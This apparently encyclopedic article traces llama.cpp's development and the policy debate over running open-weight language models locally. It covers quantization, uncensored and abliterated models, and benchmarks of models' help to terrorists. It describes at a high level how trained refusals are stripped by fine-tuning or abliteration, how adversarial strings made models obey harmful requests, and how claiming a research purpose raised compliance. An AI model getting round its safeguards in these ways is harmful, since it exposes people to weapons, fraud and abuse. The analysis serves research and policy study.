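# Georgi Gerganov's llama.cpp and the safety debate over locally run AI models

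## How llama.cpp brought language models to home computers, 2022–2023

llama.cpp is a free program that runs large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on ordinary computers without a network connection. The Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released the first version in March 2023, and almost all the tools with which people now run models at home, Ollama and LM Studio among them, have it at their core. The program has also become part of an argument about AI safety. A company that publishes a model for download cannot supervise what people then do with it on their own machines. Critics of publication worry about models that someone has stripped of their safety training. Defenders point to privacy and openness, and to the danger of leaving AI to a few firms.

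Much of this argument depends on the difference between a model and the software that runs it. A language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned as numbers called weights. Koen Vervloesem (2023) explains in *Democratizing AI with open-source language models* that each weight determines how much one input counts towards a result inside the network. The weights start out random. Training repeatedly compares the network's output with the text it should have produced and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes that file, with or without the training data and code.

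Running a trained model is called inference. The software splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), the network computes which token is likely to come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. llama.cpp is a runtime, a program that loads a model's weights and does this arithmetic. It is named after Meta's LLaMA model, which is a set of weights.

In 2022 very few people could run a large language model at home. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released to the public that November, worked only through the company's servers and had usage limits. BLOOM, a large model built by more than a thousand volunteer researchers, was free to download, but it had 176 billion weights and took up 330 GB. Local inference required a good model that was much smaller, and software that could run it without a data centre's graphics processors.

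### From ggml to llama.cpp

Gerganov came from outside the AI field. He had a master's degree in medical physics, worked in the software industry and had many hobby projects. In a March 2023 interview with The Changelog, a software podcast, he recalled that until a few months earlier he had been "a non-AI-believer" who wondered why people put so much effort into neural networks. He called that view ignorant, since he had not known the details.

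In September 2022, Gerganov was writing ggml, a small library in the programming language C for tensor algebra, which is arithmetic on large tables of numbers. He wanted it to manage memory strictly and use several processor cores at once, and he was not thinking much about neural networks. A similar library by the French programmer Fabrice Bellard gave him the idea of trying one, so he used ggml to run GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and posted the result online, where hardly anyone took an interest.

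A day or two later, by his account, OpenAI released Whisper, a model that transcribes speech, and published its weights. Gerganov compared OpenAI's code with his own and estimated that he had already written about 90 per cent of what he needed. He went on to build whisper.cpp, whose code repository dates from 25 September 2022 according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. He told The Changelog that "reimplementation" described it better than "port". The program loads the same weights that OpenAI released, but does the computations in C instead of Python.

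One of the podcast's hosts needed about 20 hours to transcribe an episode on a Mac with OpenAI's software, but only four or five minutes with whisper.cpp. This comparison overstates the improvement, since the host may have set up OpenAI's software badly, and Gerganov pointed out that whisper.cpp by default used a method of choosing words that required less computation. But whisper.cpp ran well on Apple's new laptop chips and took only a couple of commands to install, and people began to contribute to it.

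The smaller language model came from Meta, which announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta's paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reported that the 13-billion version outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times as large. The paper describes the models as "released openly", but Vervloesem writes that applicants for the weights had to fill out a form and accept a non-commercial licence, and that Meta was selective about whom it approved. Within a week the weights had leaked onto BitTorrent, a network in which users share files directly with one another, and people could get them without Meta's approval.

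Gerganov had meanwhile been trying out a way to compress Whisper's weights to four bits each. When LLaMA appeared, he estimated that 65 billion weights at four bits would need about 40 GB of memory, which a MacBook could have. On Friday 10 March he came home from work, modified code he had written for an older open model, GPT-J, and published the result that night. In the README of llama.cpp (2023), the project's introductory text, he wrote: "This was hacked in an evening - I have no idea if it works correctly." He had tested only the smallest LLaMA, whose output started coherently but typically got worse after 30 or 40 tokens. In his sample run it produced about 18 tokens a second.

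The release contained no weights, so users had to follow the README's instructions to obtain LLaMA's themselves and put them in a folder. When the hosts of The Changelog asked about Meta's terms, Gerganov said he had submitted a form and read the terms, and that "I'm not distributing it, so I think that's totally fine." His own code carried the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. Anyone running LLaMA at home was therefore subject to Meta's restrictive terms for the weights as well as the very permissive licence for the runtime.

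The files had leaked about a week before Gerganov released llama.cpp, but his program greatly increased the number of people who could use them. The programmer Simon Willison has noted that Meta's own software required Nvidia graphics hardware. Willison had the 7-billion-parameter model working on a MacBook within hours of llama.cpp's release and the 13-billion one the next morning. Within days, other people were running LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer the size of a bank card, and on a Pixel phone at around one token a second.

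The experience was poor on modest machines. In May 2023, Vervloesem tried a 13-billion-parameter model derived from LLaMA on an ageing four-core laptop and asked it how people get around Amsterdam. The answer, a paragraph in the style of a travel guide, took 15 minutes and was "vague but not incorrect".

### Fitting a model into a laptop's memory

Memory was the main obstacle, because llama.cpp loaded the whole model into the computer's working memory before generating text. The smallest LLaMA model has about 6.7 billion weights, which take up 13.4 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each, more than many laptops had in total in 2023.

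Quantization reduces this by storing each weight less precisely. Instead of the weight, the file holds a small whole number and a step size to multiply it by. If the step is 0.1, a weight of 0.33 is 3.3 steps, which rounds to 3, and the runtime reads it back as 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The error is 0.03, and for any weight within range it cannot exceed half a step, or 0.05.

Four bits can distinguish only 16 whole numbers, though, such as those from −8 to 7, which at a step of 0.1 cover weights from −0.8 to 0.7. If the whole model shared one step, a few unusually large weights would force a coarse step on all the others. llama.cpp therefore divides the weights into blocks of 32 and gives each block its own step, called its scale. With a 16-bit scale, a block takes 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. At that rate, 6.7 billion weights need about 3.8 GB.

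The version that Gerganov published on 10 March was slightly less compact. Its log gives the size of the 7-billion model as 4,017 MB, which works out at about 5 bits per weight, the figure one would expect if each block's scale took up 32 bits. The 13-billion model that Vervloesem downloaded, at 8.14 GB, comes to 5 bits as well, and so does Gerganov's estimate of 40 GB for the largest LLaMA. The 4.5-bit figure applies to the later format. For the four sizes, the weights alone need roughly this much memory:

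| LLaMA size | 16 bits per weight | 5 bits (first version) | 4.5 bits (later format) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 13.4 GB | 4.2 GB | 3.8 GB |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 8.1 GB | 7.3 GB |
| 33 billion | 66 GB | 21 GB | 19 GB |
| 65 billion | 130 GB | 41 GB | 37 GB |

Nobody had yet measured how the rounding affected the quality of the text in llama.cpp, and Gerganov listed this question among the limitations in the README. The current README lists precisions from 1.5 to 8 bits and describes a tool that scores how well a model predicts a sample text, so users can compare a compressed copy with the original.

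Frequent changes to the format also caused problems. In May 2023 the developers changed the four-bit format twice within weeks and told users in the README to requantize their old models. The problem was bound to get worse as the project added support for models other than LLaMA, each with its own internal layout.

In August 2023, the developers introduced a new file format, GGUF. A GGUF file opens with an identifying code and a version number, followed by a list of labelled facts about the model: its architecture, the length of text it can handle, and the vocabulary into which it splits words. The file then describes each table of weights, including the precision at which it is stored, and ends with the weights themselves. Because the runtime reads the information it needs to run the model from the file, developers can add labels for a new kind of model without making older files unusable.

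GGUF also made it easier for people who were not programmers to run models. In March 2023 a user had to find the weights, convert them with a Python script, quantize them and then start the program. Now one person can convert a model and upload it as a single file that everyone else can open. The current version of llama.cpp can download a model from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and start it with one command.

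### What remains of a model's safeguards

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can guard against misuse in three ways. It can train the model on example responses to decline certain requests; these trained refusals are part of the model's weights. It can add filters, separate software that checks what users type and what the model produces, and blocks some of it. It can also monitor accounts by keeping logs and suspending customers who repeatedly ask about the same dangerous subject. Filters and monitoring are provider-side controls, as is the company's ability to update a faulty model or withdraw it.

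Suppose someone asks a language model for instructions for making a poison. On a company's service, the model may refuse. If the user finds a wording that gets past the refusal, a filter may still block the answer, and if the filter misses it, the company's staff can act on the record of the exchange. When the model runs on the user's own computer, its refusal is the only one of these safeguards left, and the user can try a thousand wordings without anyone knowing.

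llama.cpp does not replace the missing controls. Its current README describes no content filter and no user accounts. That is usual for software of this kind, and it does not rule such controls out, because llama.cpp can also act as a server for many users, and a business that offers a model this way is free to add filters and accounts of its own. Whoever operates the model decides. In local inference the operator and the user are the same person.

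llama.cpp also does not remove trained refusals, which are part of the model's weights. It performs the same multiplications whether the model answers or refuses. Quantization changes every weight slightly but does not target any particular behaviour. However, llama.cpp will also run weights that someone has already altered. According to the README, fine-tuned versions of the supported models, which someone has trained further on selected data, typically work too. llama.cpp has no step that distinguishes a version fine-tuned for better Bulgarian from an uncensored one, fine-tuned so that it rarely or never refuses.

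The first LLaMA probably refused few requests to begin with. *LLaMA* reported promising results from training the models to follow instructions, but left further investigation to future work. The system Meta released mainly continued text. To produce a conversation, an early llama.cpp README, *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++*, suggested starting with a made-up transcript in which a helpful, kind and honest assistant named Bob answers a user's questions. LLaMA would then continue as Bob, taking his good manners from the prompt.

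Other groups soon supplied the missing training. Researchers at Stanford University made Alpaca by training LLaMA on instruction data generated by an OpenAI model, and another team trained Vicuna on 70,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. ChatGPT refuses requests it treats as inappropriate, so a model trained on its conversations is likely to learn some of the same refusals. Local models thus learned to refuse partly by imitating ChatGPT, but they did not gain the service's other safeguards.

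### What Gerganov said the project was for

The first README set a narrow goal of running LLaMA with 4-bit quantization on a MacBook. A revision soon afterwards added that the project was "for educational purposes" and asked readers not to judge the models by its results. Gerganov told The Changelog that he was "mostly doing it for fun" in his free time, and that he found Whisper much more useful than a text generator. He hoped to make the program more accessible and to attract enough contributors that he could get back to other things. He came closest to a view on who should control AI when he remarked that big corporations were producing and holding most of the interesting models, so running them on consumer hardware sounded interesting.

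Later in 2023 he set out the project's philosophy in a post titled "Inference at the edge". Engineers use "the edge" to mean users' own devices rather than data centres. The current README still tells contributors to read the post. In *GGML and llama.cpp join Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026), a llama.cpp developer sums up the philosophy as free, open-source software that runs efficiently on consumer hardware.

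That year Gerganov also founded a company, ggml.ai, with early funding from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Its web page, *GGML*, promises a small, simple codebase and freely available code, and encourages contributors to "try crazy ideas, build wild demos". Hugging Face bought the company in February 2026, and Nvidia's chief executive has since announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). The stated goal of llama.cpp has broadened to running language models with minimal setup and high performance on a wide range of hardware, "locally and in the cloud".

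Gerganov did not discuss misuse or regulation in the project's READMEs or in the Changelog interview, where the only permission issue raised was Meta's licence. His more recent comments, some of which Willison has collected, are also technical. In March 2026 he warned that local models often perform badly because of subtle faults in the chain of software around them, and in June he described using a local model almost daily for small maintenance jobs. Other people have argued for and against local models on safety grounds, but their arguments are not evidence of his views.

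## The first arguments over local models, 2023–2024

A month after llama.cpp's release, Willison (2023) wrote in *Thoughts on AI safety* that he was both enthusiastic and uneasy about language models on laptops. He suspected that a laptop model able to summarise text could do far more once other software let it search the web or use a calculator. OpenAI had filters to block content such as a Hitler manifesto, but a laptop owner could train a fascist model without them. He also expected scammers to use language models to conduct fake romances on a massive scale. He still leaned towards openness because he did not want a few giant companies to control the technology, but he acknowledged that he might be wrong.

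In May 2023, Eric Hartford, who makes and publishes altered models, accepted in *Uncensored Models* that a public chatbot should resist explaining how to make a bomb, but gave four reasons why people should be able to get models that do not refuse. First, he thought open models had picked up ChatGPT's refusals, along with American values and a progressive bias that other groups need not share. Second, refusals obstructed lawful uses, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it. Third, anyone who wanted to build different rules into a model needed to start from a version without OpenAI's rules. Fourth, he owned the machine the model ran on, and wrote, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." 404 Media later quoted this line in *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*, its report on venture capital money for such work.

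Owning a computer is a good reason why a software company should not overrule its user, but it is a much weaker answer to the people that user might harm. Hartford held users responsible for what they did with a model, as with a knife or a car, but people need a licence to drive a car on the road.

He also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, write a reply to his essay, which he published as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. In it, GPT-4 wrote that an extremist group would get the same tool as everyone else, and that a toaster has no comparable effect on society. When asked to defend the essay instead, GPT-4 wrote that the law should punish misuse and leave the technology alone. That works only if the police can find out who misused a model, which is harder when only the user has a record of its use.

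On 6 June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking him to account for the LLaMA leak. They complained that the model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight". They reported that LLaMA had written a note from a supposed son asking for money to get out of trouble, after ChatGPT refused the same request. They conceded that open models help researchers and competition, and that criminals had misused ChatGPT too, but they thought a company could update and control a centralized model more effectively. The letter did not mention llama.cpp. The senators asked what risk assessments Meta had done, how it had vetted applicants, and whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers.

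According to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, called the Senate letter a threat to open source. He said open source was an easy target because officials find it harder to control and some competitors would like it to disappear.

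### The irreversibility argument

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) expanded on the senators' worry about control. They argued that society must exercise any control before a developer publishes a model's weights, because afterward nobody can recall the copies, anyone with a copy can remove the trained refusals, and many people can afford to run the result.

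The claim about copies is hard to dispute. The LLaMA weights stayed in circulation after the leak, and the French company Mistral AI later released one of its models over BitTorrent, where no single party can take it down. Very large models may be a partial exception. The US telecommunications agency NTIA observed in its 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that a model's size affects how well takedown requests work, because large models more often run in commercial data centres. Quantization and llama.cpp narrow that exception by allowing larger models to run on private machines.

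Corrections are as hard to enforce as recalls. When a company fixes a fault in its own service, every customer gets the fix, but people who have downloaded a model may never install the new version, and anyone exploiting the fault has a reason not to.

Hartford's models had already shown that one person with rented computers could largely remove a model's refusals. Seger and colleagues estimated that a graduate-level course in machine learning would be enough to prepare someone to fine-tune a model. Most users do not need even that training, because they can download a version that someone else has altered.

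Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that customers could weaken the safeguards of some closed models too, by fine-tuning them through OpenAI's service. OpenAI can at least inspect the training data and cut off a customer. Removing a model's refusals does not teach it anything new. Making it better at a dangerous task takes suitable data, computing power and skill, so the danger of an uncensored model depends mainly on what the original had already learned.

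Seger and colleagues concluded that openness had so far done more good than harm, and that existing models arguably did not pose the most extreme risks. But they expected that some highly capable models, likely to appear soon, would be too risky to publish, at least at first. They argued that developers should test for dangerous abilities before release, including abilities that others might add by fine-tuning, and could widen access in stages.

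LLaMA is an awkward precedent for this advice because Meta vetted applicants before giving them the weights, and the weights leaked anyway. The argument also needs the premise that a given model would do serious harm that later defences could not prevent. Irreversibility makes a mistake permanent, but does not show how likely the mistake is.

### What llama.cpp itself adds

A determined group with some money did not need llama.cpp to run a large model. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest version of Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA that Meta released in July 2023, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. Running it took two data-centre graphics processors, which anyone could rent for about $4 an hour in total. They also noted that programmers can easily write the code to run a model, or have ChatGPT write it. Meta had its own software for running LLaMA, and Hugging Face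 offered a widely used library.

llama.cpp made more difference to people who lacked the money, the hardware or the skill, and to those who wanted no outside company involved. A specialised hosting company knows which models its customers use, as Kapoor and colleagues pointed out, and could help the developer monitor them. With local inference there is no such company to ask.

How much this matters depends on the misuse. Flooding the internet with personalised messages takes far more computing power than a laptop can supply. Seger and colleagues worried about misuse that might need only a few answers, such as finding one critical flaw in the software that runs a power grid. A slow laptop could produce a few answers, but only from a small model, and in 2023 small models were much less capable than the best ones.

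llama.cpp's code is also as hard to recall as any model. Under its MIT licence, other programmers could have carried on from their copies if Gerganov had deleted the project in the summer of 2023. A ban on the program would have hit every harmless use as well. Weights offered regulators a better point of control, since only a few organisations could afford to train a leading model.

### Privacy

The defenders' most concrete argument concerns confidential text. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can process its notes without disclosing them to a chatbot company. In *Privacy-preserving large language models for structured medical information retrieval* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2024), Wiest, Ferber and colleagues tested whether a local model was good enough for such work.

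Researchers used Llama 2 to check 500 anonymized patient histories from a Boston hospital for five features that help doctors recognise a dangerous worsening of liver disease. Three medical experts read the same histories independently and settled disagreements by discussion, and their verdicts served as the correct answers. The researchers first prompted Llama 2 to answer in a fixed data format, but the output was often defective. They switched to llama.cpp because it can restrict the model at each step to words and symbols that fit the format.

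The largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, gave these results when the prompt contained definitions but no worked example:

| Feature | Cases found (sensitivity) | Non-cases correctly cleared (specificity) | Positive findings that were correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver cirrhosis | 100% | 96% | 56% | 96% |
| Ascites (fluid in the abdomen) | 95% | 95% | 44% | 95% |
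| Abdominal pain | 84% | 97% | 86% | 95% |
| Shortness of breath | 87% | 96% | 82% | 94% |
| Confusion | 76% | 94% | 54% | 93% |

The model found every case of cirrhosis, but only 56 per cent of the patients it flagged had the disease. About 24 patients in the sample, or 5 per cent, had cirrhosis, and the model wrongly flagged about 19 of the other 476, or 4 per cent. That is accurate enough to select records for a doctor to check, but not to act on the results without that check.

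The smaller models ran on cheaper machines but were less reliable. The 7-billion-parameter version's output listed confusion for a patient whose history did not mention it. The 13-billion version was 99 per cent accurate on cirrhosis, but its accuracy fell to 77 per cent when the researchers added a worked example to the prompt. The same change slightly improved the largest model's results. That model needs about 39 GB of memory at 4.5 bits per weight, so the most reliable private option in this study required a fairly powerful computer.

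Critics can reply that confidentiality does not require published weights. In *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication*, from January 2025, researchers who could not send patient data outside their institution's firewall still used GPT-4 through a Microsoft cloud service. They found that the original Llama 2 performed poorly and replaced it with a fine-tuned version. *Bridging the gap*, a guide to using language models in healthcare from the same month, recommends local or hospital-owned hosting but warns that cost and infrastructure often rule it out.

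The reply is more convincing for hospitals than for individuals. A large institution can negotiate terms with Microsoft, while someone who wants to discuss a diagnosis or a divorce with a chatbot has to accept the standard ones. The privacy benefit and the safety worry both arise because no company can read what a user types into a local model, whether it is a patient's history or a request for a poison recipe.

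### Openness

Defenders also argue that outsiders can inspect and repair a published model, as programmers do with open-source software. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that weights are essential for several kinds of safety and security research, including research on how a model works inside. Published weights also let scientists repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire the closed models that earlier studies used. Some research needs a model without safety filters. One team simulated human behaviour online, including toxic remarks that most closed models would have suppressed.

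The comparison with software is weaker for repairs. A programmer who finds a bug can usually fix it completely and distribute the fix automatically. Seger and colleagues argued that researchers often cannot locate the cause of a fault in a model, and that their fixes tend to be partial. Users may also not want the fix, because a safety update often removes an ability. Someone who uses an image generator for nude art, for example, has a good reason to keep the old version.

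In 2023 researchers used two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to develop strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Access to open weights had helped outsiders expose a weakness in the closed products, but the research also showed attackers how to exploit it.

Seger and colleagues proposed giving selected researchers special access to a model instead of publishing its weights. Researchers can do much of their testing with only a model's answers, but they need nearly full access to study its internal workings. Seger and colleagues recognised that a company could then steer research by deciding who gets access and what they may examine, and suggested that an independent body might make those decisions. Publishing the weights only partly avoids this problem, because researchers cannot tell from the weights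 alone what data a model was trained on.

### Decentralization

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made the argument about power in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023), a response to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most advanced models. He argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee it will never be used for harm. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service. People inside the companies would still have the full model. In his view, if AI became as powerful as feared in the white paper, this would give them an enormous advantage over everyone else, including governments.

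Howard did not expect the restriction to hold. Weights are easy to copy, so criminals and states would steal them or bribe insiders, and rich organisations would train their own leading models, which then cost about $100 million each. The rest of society would face these groups without comparable tools. He preferred to regulate particular uses, hold people liable for harm, and secure sensitive equipment such as DNA printers. He reasoned that most people are not malicious and would use powerful models to create and to protect.

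Critics can accept much of this and still doubt the remedy. Having more defenders than attackers does not help if attacking is much easier than defending, and Seger and colleagues thought publication would increasingly favour attackers as models improved. Rules on use work well for a bank or a hospital, which an inspector can visit, but are much harder to apply to someone running a model alone at home.

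Seger and colleagues also questioned how much publishing model weights spreads power. Training a leading model cost between $10 million and $100 million in computing alone, and they cited a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion in the coming years. A company that publishes its weights can absorb outsiders' improvements and hire people who already know its tools. They suggested giving the public a say through elected boards, citizens' deliberation and regulation. llama.cpp illustrates their point because it let many people run Meta's models and altered versions of them, but Meta still decided whether to train and publish another.

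### Marginal risk and the advice to wait

By 2024 much of the debate had turned to how much harm a published model adds, a premise missing from the irreversibility argument. Kapoor and colleagues called this marginal risk, meaning the risk beyond what closed models and older technologies such as web search already create. In the senators' example, LLaMA would write a note from a needy son, which shows that the model lacked a safeguard. But a swindler can write such a note unaided in five minutes, so the added risk would have to come from producing many convincing notes cheaply, and from whatever gets past existing defences such as spam filters.

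Kapoor and colleagues proposed that any study of misuse should identify the threat and the likely attackers, then describe the existing risk and defences. It should then give evidence of the risk that open models add, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state its assumptions. They applied this test to seven earlier studies, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and judged six of them incomplete. They concluded that the studies could not by themselves show an increased risk from open models, but not that the studies were wrong.

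The researchers reached different conclusions about their two examples. In early 2024, they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. Attackers already had tools for finding flaws, defenders could use the new ones too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this purpose. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not drastically shift the balance towards attackers.

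They found a considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people. Image editing had long made such pictures possible, but open image generators let people without special skills produce them, and users could adapt a generator to a particular victim. The programs ran on an iPhone or a MacBook, and there were already documented victims. Gerganov wrote llama.cpp for language models rather than image generators, but these cases show that harm from local models was not just hypothetical.

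The method has limits, some of which Kapoor and colleagues stated. It does not weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. If each new model is compared only with the last one published, every step may also look small even when the total increase is large. NTIA warned that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to release another.

NTIA had to turn these considerations into advice for President Biden, who had requested a report in an October 2023 executive order. After receiving 332 public comments, it considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, or leaving them alone and perhaps promoting them. In July 2024 it chose monitoring, having found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that point or to rule them out for the future. NTIA's fact sheet (2024) applied the advice against restrictions only to systems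 then available.

The NTIA report stated that no model of the time, open or closed, offered uplift on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, meaning help beyond what a person could find on the internet. NTIA expected that this might change as models got better at multi-step reasoning. The report did not cover models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which left out the smallest LLaMA and many others that people ran on laptops. NTIA acknowledged that small models were catching up with older large ones, and that people were already making abusive sexual images with models far below the threshold.

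Local models are hard to monitor because a government can test a published model's abilities but cannot watch people use it at home. Years later, WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* still described the evidence about such use as anecdotal. NTIA also admitted that proof of a serious danger might come only after the model posing it had been released, when restricting that model would no longer help.

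NTIA's partial answer was to watch the leading closed models, because open ones were likely to reach similar abilities within months or years. That delay would give the government time to act before a dangerous ability became available for download. It therefore recommended measuring the delay, and added that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

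## Uncensored models spread, and what is known of their misuse, 2025–2026

By 2026, local models had become good enough for everyday work. In June, Gerganov was using Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, almost daily. In a comment that Willison reposted, he called it "a very capable local model for coding tasks", though he described the tasks he gave it as nothing impressive. At 4.5 bits per weight, the model's 27 billion weights need about 15 GB of memory, which some laptops have. Gerganov's own machines were more powerful than most. One had Apple's M2 Ultra desktop chip, and the other had an Nvidia RTX 5090, an expensive graphics card.

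The project also gained a larger backer in February 2026, when ggml.ai joined Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026) gave the purpose as keeping "future AI open" and supporting the people who build on llama.cpp. Some of the program's main contributors already worked at Hugging Face. Gerganov's team would keep working on llama.cpp full time and make its own technical decisions, while Hugging Face would provide long-term resources. The two teams planned to make local models easier for casual users to install and to make llama.cpp work more smoothly with Transformers, the Hugging Face library that most developers use to define new models. Willison thought the work on Transformers could let new models run in llama.cpp as soon as they came out.

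Version 1.0.0 followed on 13 November. Bevenius (2026), in *llama.cpp v1.0.0*, wrote that the software ran on anything from home computers to large companies' servers. The developers promised to mark incompatible changes more clearly because so many applications now depended on their code, according to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026).

Hugging Face now employs the makers of llama.cpp, the main local runtime, and hosts thousands of uncensored models that people can run with it. It has more control over the models than over the runtime, because it can take models off its website, while other programmers could remove any check it added to the runtime.

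Nvidia may soon own both, having agreed in September to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the companies expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Huang promised that the site would remain open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. He listed safety among the things Nvidia could help improve, but did not mention uncensored models. Gerganov wrote that llama.cpp would keep supporting all makes of hardware, and that Nvidia's engineers had been contributing to it for more than a year.

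### How many uncensored models there are

Abliteration edits a model's weights directly to remove its trained refusals. WNYC reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said this work had once required a senior data scientist, but anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop could now do it. Researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumbered those uncensored by other methods.

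Other counts look inconsistent with these. The Financial Times reported 3,500 variants and 13 million downloads, citing the developer of one abliteration program. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories, the pages where people publish models, in September 2025, which is more than WNYC's figure from eight months later.

The counts differ mainly because they cover different things. The program's author counted only models made with that program. WNYC's figure includes abliterated models made with any program. Sokhansanj searched names, labels and descriptions for 18 keywords, which picked up models uncensored by any method. Because his keywords included "roleplay", the search may also have picked up models for role-playing games that kept most of their refusals. Several repositories may also hold the same altered model at different precisions. But a keyword search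 misses any uncensored model whose maker did not advertise it as one.

Sokhansanj tested a selection of the models with requests for election disinformation, criminal instructions and ways around regulations. The unmodified models complied with 18.8 per cent of the unsafe requests and the modified ones with 74.1 per cent on average. Size made little difference, and some models with 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a home computer, complied as often as models with 70 billion. The smaller models' answers may still be less informed and contain more mistakes, which a compliance rate does not measure.

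More than half of the repositories used GGUF, llama.cpp's file format, so uploaders clearly had home users in mind. However, the most downloaded versions stored their weights at 16 bits or more. These need several times as much memory as a four-bit copy, which suggests that many downloads went to people who had powerful machines or wanted to alter or compress the model themselves. The top 5 per cent of uploaders accounted for over 60 per cent of downloads. A website that wanted to reduce the supply could therefore start with a few accounts, though other users could re-upload the same files.

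Hugging Face counts downloads per repository and does not publish how many different people made them, so 13 million downloads cannot be read as 13 million users. The number of users could be lower, because someone who rents a new cloud computer each day may download the same model each time. It could also be higher, because a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and Hugging Face does not show downloads for some repositories.

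Even an exact count of users would not show how many of them did harm. Several people on the social network X said they used abliterated models to generate pornography. Schwartz pointed to cybersecurity research as a legitimate use, and Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, said police might use such a model to simulate terrorist attacks.

The growth has alarmed some American politicians. In April 2026, NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the House of Representatives. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican who was among them, said afterwards that such software was available on "kind of the black market". It is available on ordinary public websites, so it is easier to obtain and to count than black-market software would be.

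### Testing whether models will help terrorists

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit organisation, tried to measure what a terrorist could get from a model. It funded its benchmark's pilot itself and launched it at the United Nations during Counter-Terrorism Week, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation. The researchers gave 27 models, 23 with open weights and four closed, a series of requests based on real terrorist activity and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Two of the open models were versions that other people had uncensored and published for download.

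About a third of the responses gave usable uplift towards making a weapon or planning an attack. The models refused 57 per cent of the requests outright and answered another 15 per cent after warning that the request was dangerous. They refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but complied with about two thirds of those about avoiding detection or using AI to plan and carry out operations.

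The researchers worded each request in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as a question from a researcher. Compliance was 17 per cent with the harmful purpose and 42 per cent with the research purpose, although the technical content was the same. Many refusals depended on what users said about themselves, which a model cannot check.

The two uncensored models complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. Among the other models, safety did not depend on whether the weights were open or closed. The safest were Anthropic's closed Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. The Chinese company MiniMax's model was close behind. A developer can therefore train an open model to refuse about as reliably as a closed one, but outsiders can remove those refusals, as they had from the two uncensored models.

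The comparison also leaves out the ability of companies running closed services to monitor accounts over time, an important advantage, because each test consisted of one question and one answer.

To test whether the models' answers added anything to public information, the researchers had an AI agent run equivalent web searches and gather what a competent person could have found in a similar time. They then compared the results with the answers. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public material. Nine gave at least one that the researchers judged accurate and detailed enough to act on.

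This result is more worrying than NTIA's 2024 conclusion that no model offered uplift on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The two are not directly comparable, because the newer category includes explosives, and a model could give dangerous help with those without knowing any biology. One such answer was also enough to put a model among the 15. But the comparison with web search at least addresses marginal risk, which many earlier studies did not address properly.

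Tech Against Terrorism regards its figures as lower bounds, since a real user could rephrase a refused request or keep the conversation going. That is reasonable for the models' willingness to help but less certain for uplift, because the researchers graded written answers and did not observe whether people with those answers got further than people with a search engine. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. Its averages also depend on which models and requests it chose; the two uncensored models, for example, raised the compliance rate.

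A larger test followed in October. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reported that three in five models failed it. Kitson (2026), in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, put the number of systems tested at more than 130. The 60 per cent is a share of systems that fell below a pass mark, while the earlier third was a share of responses, so the two figures do not show that models became twice as dangerous between July and October.

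### Attacks and plots involving AI

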